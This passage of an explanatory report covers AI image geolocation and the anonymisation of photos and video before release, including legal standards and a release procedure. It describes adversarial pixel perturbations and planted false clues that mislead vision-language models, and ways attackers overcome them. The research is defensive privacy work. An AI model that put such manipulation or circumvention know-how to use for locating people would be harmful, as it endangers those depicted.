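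This argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. Ten releases that each add seven photos per thousand together do as much damage as one that adds 70, though none looks serious alone. Developers should also compare a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model from two years earlier.

#### Openness and restriction

Open-weight models have important advantages for privacy. People releasing images can test sensitive ones without uploading them, and investigators can check footage without leaving a record of their searches with an AI provider. Researchers can also examine and change how the models work, which made the steering experiments possible. Keeping all capable models closed would concentrate the ability to locate people among a few companies and the governments they choose to serve.

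The strongest argument for restricting the publication of models is that nobody can recall a published model or see how people use it. Anthropic discovered the surveillance projects in Mali and Iran because their developers used its hosted models. If they had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no records to examine and no accounts to close.

Anthropic acknowledges the many benefits of open-weight models but calls for more research into making them safe. It sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. Still, its measurements show the limits of its own safeguards. In its test with Twitter posts, the best Claude model located users' homes with a median error of 20.1 km. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 were not far behind, at 26.4 km and 31.0 km. Anthropic concludes that the core skills are now common across models.

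Withholding a stronger model's weights can still keep unmonitored users from getting its extra accuracy for a while. It doesn't protect photos that public models can already locate, and the delay lasts only until another developer releases an equally accurate model. The value of the delay depends on how long a location must stay secret. A year could protect a witness who needs to stay hidden for a few months. It would do much less for a child whose home appears in a photo, because the family may still live there when the next model comes out.

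## Editing the background and what it costs

Chatbots will often answer "Where is this?", so anyone who wants to hide a photo's location has to edit the photo before releasing it. They can remove or replace revealing details, such as a shop sign, or they can leave the scene as it is and mislead a model with pixel changes too faint for most people to notice.

### Pixel changes that mislead a model

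Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, tried to make VLMs refuse private questions about a photo, such as what its owner earns, while still answering harmless ones. Their program looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; 0.6\,L_{\text{private}}(x+\delta)+0.4\,L_{\text{harmless}}(x+\delta),\qquad |\delta_i|\le 6$$

where $x$ is the photo. $L_{\text{private}}$ is low when the model declines the private questions, and $L_{\text{harmless}}$ is low when it answers the others. No colour value may change by more than 6 on the scale from 0 to 255. The program takes up to 1,200 small steps, using the model's own parameters to calculate which way to nudge each pixel.

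This worked well against the model used in the calculation. Three older open-weight models had answered 77% to 94% of the private questions, and the changes cut that to between 14% and 25%. But the protection mostly disappeared with other models. On questions left out of the calculation, the targeted model answered 32% to 36%, while the other models answered 66% to 93%.

The calculation exploits the exact way one model turns pixels into numbers, and another model does this differently. An attacker can try a second chatbot without understanding any of this. Whoever released the photo can't update copies of it when new models come out.

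Processing the image again can also weaken the protection. The protective changes are in the fine detail, and resizing averages neighbouring pixels while JPEG compression discards fine detail. An attacker can go further with purification, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, replacing much of the original fine detail.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, designed changes that carry over better to models they couldn't inspect. They used GeoCLIP, a program that turns photos and map coordinates into vectors and places each photo's vector close to that of its location. Their system chooses a false location $G'$ and partly regenerates the photo with a diffusion model. At each step it adjusts the picture to increase

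$$\frac{V(x)\cdot L(G')}{\lVert V(x)\rVert\,\lVert L(G')\rVert}$$

where $V(x)$ is the photo's vector and $L(G')$ is the false location's. This is the cosine similarity that person-matching programs use. The table shows how often five commercial models located DoxBench photos of people at homes, before and after the changes.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1 → 2.3% | 59.3 → 33.2% |
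| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4 → 2.3% | 56.8 → 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2 → 3.0% | 61.1 → 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8 → 4.3% | 50.6 → 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9 → 0.0% | 29.8 → 18.2% |

The changes hid the street much better than the city, which may be enough for someone who only wants to hide a home address. They worked less well once the photos were processed. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.5 located 23.3% of the unprotected originals to within a kilometre, and none of the protected photos. That share rose to 10.0% when the protected photos were resized and JPEG-compressed, and to 13.3% when they were purified. Wang and colleagues say that resizing and compression didn't weaken the defence, because the average error rose, but the share within a kilometre matters more to someone hiding an address. The percentages fit a sample of about 30 photos, rather than the 150 the paper describes,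 so 10% may be only three photos.

They also tested a stronger attacker that combined the answers of all five models. It placed 10.0% of protected photos within a kilometre of their true location, compared with 16.7% of unprotected ones. They didn't test an attack designed to defeat this defence, and they accept that the protection may weaken against one.

### Finding and replacing the clues

Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VeilLens*, describe a system that edits the revealing details themselves. The user first chooses how much the photo may reveal, such as the region but not the city. The system then works in four steps:

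1. GPT-5 names the clues. For each one it gives a short description, such as "yellow stop sign beside road", and says whether the clue points to a country, a city or a street. It also separates the revealing features, such as a place name, from neutral ones, such as colour and shape.
2. A detection program finds each object from its description, and a second program traces its outline. The wording matters, because the detector found the right object 89% of the time from short descriptions like this, but only 64% of the time from bare labels such as "sign".
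3. The user accepts or rejects each proposed edit. A diffusion model repaints the accepted areas, with instructions to keep the neutral features and leave out the revealing ones. A depth map helps it preserve the shape of the scene.
4. GPT-5 examines the whole edited photo again. If it can still infer too much, the system covers the areas it has already handled, looks for weaker clues and repeats the process. If it runs out of rounds or clues, it reports that it couldn't confirm the protection.

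In one driving image from Jena, the system repainted the licence plates and a direction sign naming Weimar, changing 0.9% of the pixels. In another, from Krefeld, it also repainted a church tower and an election poster.

The main test used 500 Cityscapes images, mostly of German cities, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacker. Jin and colleagues measured the share of changed pixels in 100 of them.

| Treatment | Located within 0.5 km | Located within 10 km | Pixels changed |
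|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 74.4% | – |
| Blurring text | 37.6% | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| MM-PGD (pixel changes) | 30.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| Random noise | 28.0% | 57.8% | 9.8% |
| GeoShield (pixel changes) | 25.2% | 49.8% | 99.3% |
| Direct editing with GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 38.2% | 99.8% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% | 19.7% |

Random noise worked better than one of the two purpose-built pixel defences and almost as well as the other. GeoShield also distorted the pictures more than the noise did, by a standard measure of visible difference. Much of these defences' effect on a strong model may come from lowering image quality. Blurring text barely helped, so covering signs may not be enough.

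VeilLens and GPT-Image-2 differ by only 14 photos, which could be chance, and their results against Gemini 3 Flash were nearly equal (14.4% and 14.2%). The better reason to prefer VeilLens is that it leaves about four-fifths of the picture untouched and shows the user what it changed.

After the edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro still placed 73 of the 500 photos (14.6%) within half a kilometre. The system also missed its target of keeping guesses more than 10 km from the true location for more than a third of the photos. More rounds of editing may help. In a separate test on 100 photos, the share located within a kilometre fell from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three.

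Cityscapes has been public since 2016, and models may have memorized some of it, so Jin and colleagues also tested 200 street-level photos of 20 cities around the world from the mapping service Mapillary. Gemini 3 Flash placed 14.5% of the originals within half a kilometre of their true location, compared with 4.5% of the edited versions. Within a kilometre, the share fell less, from 21.0% to 14.0%. This shows that the method works outside German streets, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because Mapillary's photos are public too.

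The VeilLens paper assumes that an attacker may know how VeilLens works, but it reports no test against such an attacker. The attacking models received nearly the same instructions as the model that finds the clues, so they probably looked for much the same things. An informed attacker might instead ignore anything that looks repainted and concentrate on the road layout.

VeilLens also sends the unedited photo to OpenAI. On 100 Cityscapes images, the GPT-5 version reduced the share located to within half a kilometre from 38% to 9%. A version using an open-weight model run locally reduced it to 18%, so a shelter that can't upload its photos would get about two-thirds of the benefit.

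The researchers also showed 25 people eight examples of original and edited pictures, six of them about location. In 106 of 150 responses (70.7%), participants preferred the edited version, and 13 of the 25 rated their willingness to use the tool at least 6 out of 7. Participants had already seen what a model could infer from the original, which probably pushed them towards the edited one. The edits were highlighted, so the study can't show whether an unsuspecting viewer would notice them.

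### Planting a false location

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replace location clues with misleading ones. Their system, GeoShift, looks for another place with similar climate, vegetation and building density, then edits about three details so that they all point there. In a photo of a sailing ship in San Diego, it changed the word "BERKELEY" to "SYDNEY" and the US flag to an Australian one. It also added a nearly invisible watermark naming Sydney.

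The test used 525 outdoor photos from around the world, without famous landmarks. The attacking model first listed the clues, then used web search to narrow the location from country to street. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

| Treatment | Located within 1 km | Located within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Faint watermark only | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing the clues | 10.9% | 44.0% |
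| Asking an image generator to move the scene | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

With GeoShift, the stronger Gemini 3 Flash located 3.8% of images to within a kilometre, down from 25.7%. Removing the clues was much less effective in the GPT-5-mini test, perhaps because an attacker can still reason from whatever remains, while a false clue can lead the model to a wrong answer.

This is the only defence described here that was tested against attackers whose instructions drew on knowledge of how it works. Shi and colleagues told Gemini to match the overall look of the scene, which raised the share of photos it placed within a kilometre to 5.7%. When they let it give three guesses, at least one fell within a kilometre for 9.0% of the photos. Telling it to discard conflicting clues helped less than allowing three guesses. The paper gives no result for three guesses on unedited photos,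 so some of the increase from allowing them may have nothing to do with knowing the defence. The researchers also did not train a model to recognize the edits.

In 65% of the cases where the defence failed, the attacking model flagged contradictions between the clues. Releasing several photos of one place makes such contradictions more likely, unless all the photos point to the same false location. A convincing false location is also dangerous, because a stalker might go there and find somebody else.

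### Editing street datasets by context

Aufschläger and colleagues, whose whole-body replacement appeared earlier, published a system in March 2026 that also edits other parts of a street scene. Fixed programs replace pedestrians and blur licence plates. AI agents then look for other identifying details, repaint them and check the result, for up to three rounds. When looking, they consider whether each detail is on public or private property. On 1,525 Cityscapes images, the agents found 1,107 details that the fixed programs had missed. More than half were markings on vehicles, and most of the rest were signs and other text.

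They also miss many private areas. On 2,989 photos in which people had marked these areas, the system covered about 26% of the marked area, compared with 78% for a program trained on such markings.

The researchers didn't test geolocation. Their system leaves traffic signs unaltered because they are public information, so a direction sign naming a town stays readable. This suits driving software, which needs readable signs, but it can reveal where the car was. The person-matching test also didn't cover an attacker who knew about the defence. It used matching software trained only on original pictures, but an informed attacker could retrain the software on anonymized ones.

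### Editing one street photo

Suppose the person releasing the photo of the woman in the green coat doesn't mind revealing the city but wants to hide the block. The uncropped original also shows a street nameplate at the left edge and an unusual balcony above the pharmacy.

The results from Shi and colleagues suggest where to start. When Gemini placed a photo within a kilometre, its reasoning mentioned signs 69% of the time, small street fixtures 66% and building architecture 56%. Vegetation and climate mattered more for placing a photo in the right region. Models' explanations aren't always reliable, but they give the releaser a sensible first list:

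| Detail | What it could reveal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Street nameplate | The street | Crop, since nothing else at that edge matters |
| Unusual balcony | The building | Crop |
| Half the pharmacy's name | A few shops | Replace with a plain panel |
| Tram stop reflected in the window | Which shops face a stop | Replace with dark glass |
| Ordinary paving and street trees | The region or city | Keep |
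| Short shadows | A time near midday | Keep, but leave the exact time out of the caption |

Both the sign and the reflection have to be replaced because each narrows the search, and together they may single out the pharmacy. Suppose the city has 200 pharmacies, of which one in 20 fits the visible half of the name and one in eight faces a tram stop. If those two facts are unrelated, only about one pharmacy fits both. Replacing only the reflection leaves 10 candidates, replacing only the name leaves 25, and replacing both leaves all 200.

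Even 200 possible shopfronts are too few to protect the location if the building is distinctive. An attacker who spends two minutes comparing each one with Street View can check them all in less than seven hours. The balcony therefore has to be removed too, and a tight crop around the people may be better than careful repainting.

Whoever releases the photo should then repeat the location test on the edited version, using a different model from the one that suggested the edits. They should run the test again after telling the model that the picture was edited. Someone who knows the area should also look at the photo, because a regular customer may recognize the door.

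### When an edit spoils the photo

A news photo may be evidence that something happened in a particular place. Repainting the pharmacy sign would remove a detail that an investigator could compare with a map, and one generated patch would give anybody who disputes the event a reason to call the whole picture fake. A false sign is worse, because the photo then supports an untrue claim. Even the faint pixel changes made by the method from Wang and colleagues can damage small text. A newsroom would do better to crop the photo or cover the detail with a solid block, and tell readers what it has hidden. The remaining pixels then stay as the camera recorded them, and the newsroom can keep the original for verification.

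Edited images can teach software things that aren't true if they are used as training data. A program learning to read road signs would learn from invented ones, and one learning what Californian streets look like might be trained on images that contain Australian flags. Aufschläger and colleagues measured part of this problem with software that labels each pixel as road, building, person and so on. They compared its labels for the original and edited images, with a score of 1 meaning complete agreement. Their system scored 0.877 overall and 0.778 for people. SVIA, an older system that also replaces buildings, roads and signs, scored 0.478. Aufschläger and colleagues didn't train new software on the edited images, so the effect on a finished product is still unknown.

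An edit can also draw attention to what it hides or leave it recognizable. One blank sign in a row of lettered shopfronts shows an attacker where to look, and a black shape with the outline of a church tower may still identify the church. Cropping out the whole area is better in those cases, as long as the exported file contains no uncropped preview. Cropping works best when the clue is near the edge and isn't important to the photo.

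Sometimes the clue to a photo's location is also its subject, such as a damaged building or the view from a witness's window. Shi and colleagues found that 35% of their failures involved scenes so distinctive that small edits couldn't disguise them. If such a photo would endanger somebody by revealing the location, and no crop passes the test, the releaser should withhold it.

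## Deciding whether and how to release images

Attack tests and edits show a releaser what an attacker could probably do with the images, but not how much risk is acceptable. That depends partly on the law and partly on who could be hurt and what the images are for.

### Legal tests of anonymity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the law, a person is identifiable if the releaser or anyone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and technological developments.

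The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same wording in a related law in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with the names replaced by codes that only the Board could link back to them. The Court held that the comments could be personal data for the Board but not for Deloitte, provided Deloitte couldn't work out who wrote them, even by cross-checking other information. It also repeated an earlier ruling that a method of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the risk is insignificant in practice, for instance because identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

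This helps a hospital that shares video with one laboratory much more than it helps somebody who posts a photo online. Anyone can see a public photo, including the people best able to identify its subject. In an earlier case about a press release that didn't name its subject, the Court examined whether readers could use the internet to identify the person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, points out in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that those readers included investigative journalists.

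These guidelines are a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for comments. They are the most detailed official account of which attackers matter. Depending on the case, a releaser may have to consider partners, neighbours, journalists, rogue employees, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would try to identify anyone, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in the dataset. If one person remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the releaser handles that person's data separately.

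A person can also be identified without being named, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of the guidelines' examples, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. By this standard, a video dataset may well contain personal data if software can follow an unnamed pedestrian from clip to clip.

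Cheap AI mainly weakens the argument that identifying someone would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identification, including gathering facts from scattered public sources. Web-search agents cost a few dollars per attempt, so it is hard to call a search disproportionate. AI makes less difference when the fact needed to identify someone is in a hospital's private appointment system.

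The EU may still change its definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed that information wouldn't necessarily count as personal data even if somebody could use it to identify a person, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The member states rejected that change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they would keep the current definition and add wording on when someone is identifiable. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. *Plenary round-up* (European Parliament Research, 2026) mentions late-November votes on two other simplification packages but not this one. The existing definition therefore still applies in December 2026.

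#### The UK's motivated intruder

UK law has the same Recital 26. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, tells anyone releasing data to apply it by imagining a motivated intruder. Its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public records and asks people who might know more. It lists AI chatbots among the intruder's likely sources. The guidance dates from March 2025, according to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, and the ICO is reviewing it because of a new data law.

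The ICO considers some professionals unlikely to be intruders if they have a duty of confidentiality. The pharmacist who recognizes the woman in the green coat would therefore probably add less to the assessed risk of identification than the woman's former partner, even though both could recognize her by the coat equally easily.

The ICO also says that the mere possibility of an educated guess isn't a data protection risk, because the intruder needs a degree of certainty. That is a sensible limit on a privacy law, but it leaves out the harm that guessing can cause, as it did when a crowd accused the two men named Steve Grove.

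#### HIPAA's list

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health-care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. One way to comply is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. The list in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) includes "Full face photographic images and any comparable images", licence plates, voice prints and any other unique identifying characteristic. The provider must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient.

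This method doesn't require the provider to imagine an attacker or estimate the cost of an attack. The list stays the same however cheap AI becomes. A hospital would still be unwise to regard a video as finished once it has blacked out every face and removed the sound, because a rare tattoo, or perhaps an unusual walk, could count as a unique characteristic.

The knowledge condition also gives hospitals an awkward incentive not to run attack tests on their own videos. If a test identifies a patient, the hospital probably has actual knowledge that the video is identifying, which it may not have if it never runs a test. HIPAA's other method avoids much of this problem because an expert must find that the risk of identification is very small, considering what else the recipient could reasonably obtain. Cheap AI can clearly change that finding.

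Images that fail a legal test of anonymity may still be legal to publish. In the EU, the releaser needs a legal basis, such as consent, even if the images are called "anonymous." Member states must provide exemptions for journalism where free expression requires them.

### A procedure for release

The ICO recommends considering the form of release first, then assessing the data, anonymizing it, testing the result, adjusting it and documenting the decision. For images, a fuller version has ten steps:

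1. **State the purpose.** Decide what the images are for and how little detail would be enough. Software that detects pedestrians doesn't need readable shop signs. In the EU, even blurring a face counts as processing personal data, so the releaser needs a legal basis before starting.
2. **Name the people at risk and the harm.** Include bystanders, residents of any building shown and people whom somebody could mistake for the subject. The ICO suggests consulting groups that represent them, such as trade unions or patient groups.
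3. **Choose the attackers.** Consider a stranger, an acquaintance and an organization with its own gallery. For a public release, the EDPB's simplified approach can save time: assume that any attacker has all the information and tools that some attacker could get.
4. **Sample the images.** Draw them at random from the treated dataset, and test unusually sensitive images separately. Write down in advance which result would stop the release.
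5. **Run the attack tests.** Test the face, the body, the background and the combined clues.
6. **Edit.** Improve the treatment for the whole dataset. If six of 300 test images fail and the releaser repairs only those six, the similar images outside the sample stay as they were.
7. **Retest on new images.** Report every round, including the failures. If 1% of images are identifiable, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. Somebody who draws ten samples has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result.
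8. **Choose the form of access.** This may differ from the plan in step 1.
9. **Record the decision.** Keep the test results, the attackers left out, the reasons and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. The EDPB says that controllers should keep records of both the anonymization and the testing.
10. **Set a date for review.** Bring it forward if somebody publishes a new attack or a dataset that could be linked to the images, or if new recipients ask for access.

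### What a sample of 300 images can show

Suppose a releaser has 100,000 images and draws 300 independent ones at random. The attack tests identify someone in six, so the estimate is 2%, or 2,000 images. Another sample might have contained three such images or ten. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

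Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate (0.02), $n$ is the number of test images (300), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% range. The range is 0.92% to 4.29%, or roughly 900 to 4,300 images.

If the tests identify nobody, the $3/n$ rule from the face tests puts the upper bound at 1%, which is still 1,000 images. Lowering that bound to 100 images would take about 3,000 test images with no identifications.

Under the EDPB's rule, one identifiable person is enough to make a dataset personal data. A sample of practical size can therefore easily show that a dataset isn't anonymous, but not that it is. The releaser needs another reason to believe that the untested images are safe, such as a check that a solid rectangle covers every person in all 100,000 images.

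#### Repeated people and places

The calculation assumes 300 independent images, but frames from the same drive tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of test images in each group, such as a drive, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 300 images come from 30 drives, with ten from each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. They then contain about as much information as 55 independent images. The estimate stays at 2%, but the range widens to between about 400 and 9,900 images.

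If nobody is identified, $\rho$ can't be estimated from the results. The cautious choice is to treat each drive as a single test, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 10%.

The share of people who can be identified can also be very different from the share of images that identify someone. Suppose each person appears in 20 images, and each image has an independent 2% chance of identifying them. The chance that at least one image identifies them is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. These chances are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower. A releaser should measure it by sampling people instead of images.

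A random sample may miss the most dangerous images. If 100 of 100,000 images show the entrance to a shelter, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. The releaser should search for such images and check all of them.

None of these ranges covers attackers who are better equipped than the tester, such as an agency with a larger gallery.

### Choosing a form of access

A releaser can often reduce the risk by changing who gets the images, or by sharing something other than the images.

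| Form | What others get | Main remaining risk | Can the releaser end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The edited images | Anyone can attack them, now or later | No |
| Controlled access | Approved use of the images | A leak, or a careless or dishonest user | Yes, unless users have copies |
| Derived data | Labels, measurements or totals | Small groups and detailed measurements | Not once it is public |
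| Synthetic data | Newly generated images | People or places copied from the originals | Not once it is public |
| Withholding | Nothing | Theft of the originals, and the loss of any benefit | Nobody has access |

Controlled access works best when researchers analyse the images on the releaser's computers and take away only checked results. Sending them the files under a contract gives much weaker protection. The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. The EDPB accepts contracts only as an addition to technical measures.

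The main advantage of controlled access is that it usually excludes acquaintances, who need the least technology to identify someone. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute with a well-protected table of medical records. The institute assumes that the table could leak one day, so it considers hackers, accidental recipients and public authorities. But it thinks a leak is extremely unlikely to reach people who know the patients. It couldn't make that argument if it published the table online.

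Derived data can be much safer than images, but totals sometimes reveal facts about individuals. In another EDPB example, a company publishes the combined pay of its six engineers (€550,000), and an internal report gives the total for five of them (€480,000). Anyone who has both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The same subtraction works on counts from video. If one table shows three wheelchair users at a clinic entrance, and the same table without one known visitor shows two, that visitor uses a wheelchair. Detailed measurements can be just as revealing, since software has identified people from stick figures alone.

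Synthetic data isn't automatically anonymous either, because a generator may have memorized some of its training images. Publishing the generator can be riskier still. *ReGenHuman* warns that attacks can recover identifying frames from a trained model's parameters.

The EDPB suggests a comparison that can reveal such leaks. Let $D$ be the original dataset, $D'$ the same dataset without one person's images, and $A$ the process that produces the synthetic version. The releaser produces $A(D)$ and $A(D')$ and tries to infer something about that person from each. If the inference works only with $A(D)$, the synthetic data reveals information taken from that person's images. If it works equally well with both, it relies on general patterns, such as what people of that age tend to wear. Retraining the generator for every person would take far too much computation, but a releaser could do it for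 a few people who stand out.

### Future attackers

Nobody can recall the copies of a published image. The ICO says it is almost impossible to retract public data after discovering that people in it are identifiable. The EDPB notes that anonymous data can become personal data again as tools improve and more information becomes available, and that anyone using it at that point becomes accountable under the GDPR.

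Publishers can't test images against models that don't exist yet, and they would never release anything if they assumed that future attackers could do anything. The European Data Protection Board's standard is to consider what is reasonably foreseeable. One practical rule is to assume that software will eventually use any clue that a skilled investigator could use today. An image should therefore fail a test for public release if a model comes close to locating it, for example by naming the right street but the wrong building. Covering identifying details with a solid block is also safer than blurring them or making faint pixel changes, which a later model may overcome.

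Waiting sometimes helps. If a witness is in danger only until a trial ends, their photo may be safe to publish afterwards, even though identification tools will have improved.

When the evidence is uncertain, controlled access is the better first choice because the releaser can make the images public later but can't undo a public release. Starting with a small group also lets outside researchers look for weaknesses while the releaser can still fix them.

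Reviewing a public release is still worthwhile, because the releaser can stop distributing the files, warn the people in them and hold back further images that would make identification easier. The ICO describes a public authority that gave a researcher statistics about a programme for three years but refused to provide the same kind of statistics in the fourth. By then, they had become riskier to release because the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to identify them, and press reports contained more details.

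### The case against too much caution

Withholding images also harms people, though the victims are harder to identify. *ReGenHuman* argues that hospitals, classrooms and workplaces have much to gain from video AI but can't openly release the data needed to develop it, so AI performs worse in these settings. If a patient falls because the ward's monitoring software was trained on unsuitable videos, a privacy report won't include the fall.

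Too much caution can protect powerful people. A police force could refuse to publish body-camera footage of a beating because a bystander might be identifiable. Covering the bystander and publishing the rest would usually be better. Hiding the location can also weaken footage as evidence.

The law doesn't require releases to be perfectly safe. The ICO tells anyone releasing data to disregard purely hypothetical risks. According to The Data Brief, a legal newsletter, the UK ruling in *Spivack* confirmed that no rule requires organizations to withhold small datasets just because somebody might de-anonymize them.

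This is a strong argument against refusing by default, but a weaker one against controlled access, which preserves much of the research value. Controlled access favors universities, which can meet the conditions more easily than independent researchers or volunteer investigators can. Anyone deciding whether to release images should therefore record what each restriction would prevent, and whom it would disadvantage, as carefully as they record the risk of identification.

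### Three decisions at the same measured rate

In each of the following cases, a releaser tests 300 independent images or clips, each of a different person, and the attacks identify six people, a measured rate of 2%.

#### A driving dataset

A carmaker wants to publish 100,000 street images for training pedestrian-detection software. About 2,000 of the images may identify someone. Most of these people are crossing a road, but a few are entering a clinic, a mosque or a shelter. The cities and approximate dates are already public, so the main attackers are strangers running bulk searches and acquaintances looking for one person.

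The carmaker shouldn't publish this version, but it can easily improve it because no single frame is essential. It can delete every frame near a sensitive building and keep only one clip of each person. It can then replace the remaining pedestrians and retest on drives it hasn't used before. The street-editing system from Aufschläger and colleagues could help with the records, because it logs what it found and why, and sends failed edits to a person for review. The log can't list details the system overlooked, so people still need to check a sample.

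If the new test identifies nobody, public release is reasonable. People might still be identifiable in up to 1% of the images, but those images would be unlikely to show anything damaging. The carmaker should avoid calling the dataset anonymous based on the sample alone, and in the EU it needs a legal basis in case some people remain identifiable. If the test still identifies people, the carmaker can give researchers controlled access to the images and publish only labels and totals.

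#### One protest photo

A newsroom has a photo of a police officer striking a marcher, with 20 other marchers in the background. It has blacked out every face. Based on similar photos in its archive, it estimates that each of the 20 has a 2% chance of being identified, though the archive is only a rough guide to this photo. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would be identified is about 33%.

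That probably understates the danger if the police arrest people for marching, because the police have photos and records that the newsroom doesn't. Privacy International also warns that the ability to work out where photos were taken may discourage people from assembling and speaking freely, so the harm could reach people who stay away from the next march. But the photo may be the only evidence of the assault.

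The newsroom should crop out the 20 marchers, since the assault is visible without them, and ask the victim for permission to publish the rest. It should keep the original for a court or a trusted investigator. If the victim refuses, or can't be reached and would be identifiable to the police by their clothes, the newsroom should publish a written account instead. In a country where marching is safe and the marchers wanted publicity, it could reasonably publish the whole photo even if the risk were the same 2%.

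#### Clinical video

A hospital wants to share videos of patients walking so that researchers can develop software to detect early signs of Parkinson's disease. The hospital has blacked out the faces and removed the sound, but six of 300 patients are still identifiable, mostly to people who know how they walk. An employer or relative who recognized a patient could learn of a diagnosis the patient had kept private.

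More editing won't solve this problem, because researchers need to see the same walk that identifies a patient, and even stick figures would preserve it. Public release would therefore expose roughly one patient in 50 to the people most likely to recognize them, and neither the hospital nor the patient could undo it.

The hospital should instead ask for the patients' consent and let approved researchers analyse the videos on its own computers, without downloading them. It should exclude anyone who knows a patient, log what the researchers do, and leave out patients whose condition is so rare that the diagnosis alone would identify them. The 2% would then be much less worrying, because it measures what acquaintances could do, and they would no longer see the videos. The hospital can publish average walking speeds and stride lengths for large groups, so other researchers can check some of the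 findings without the videos.
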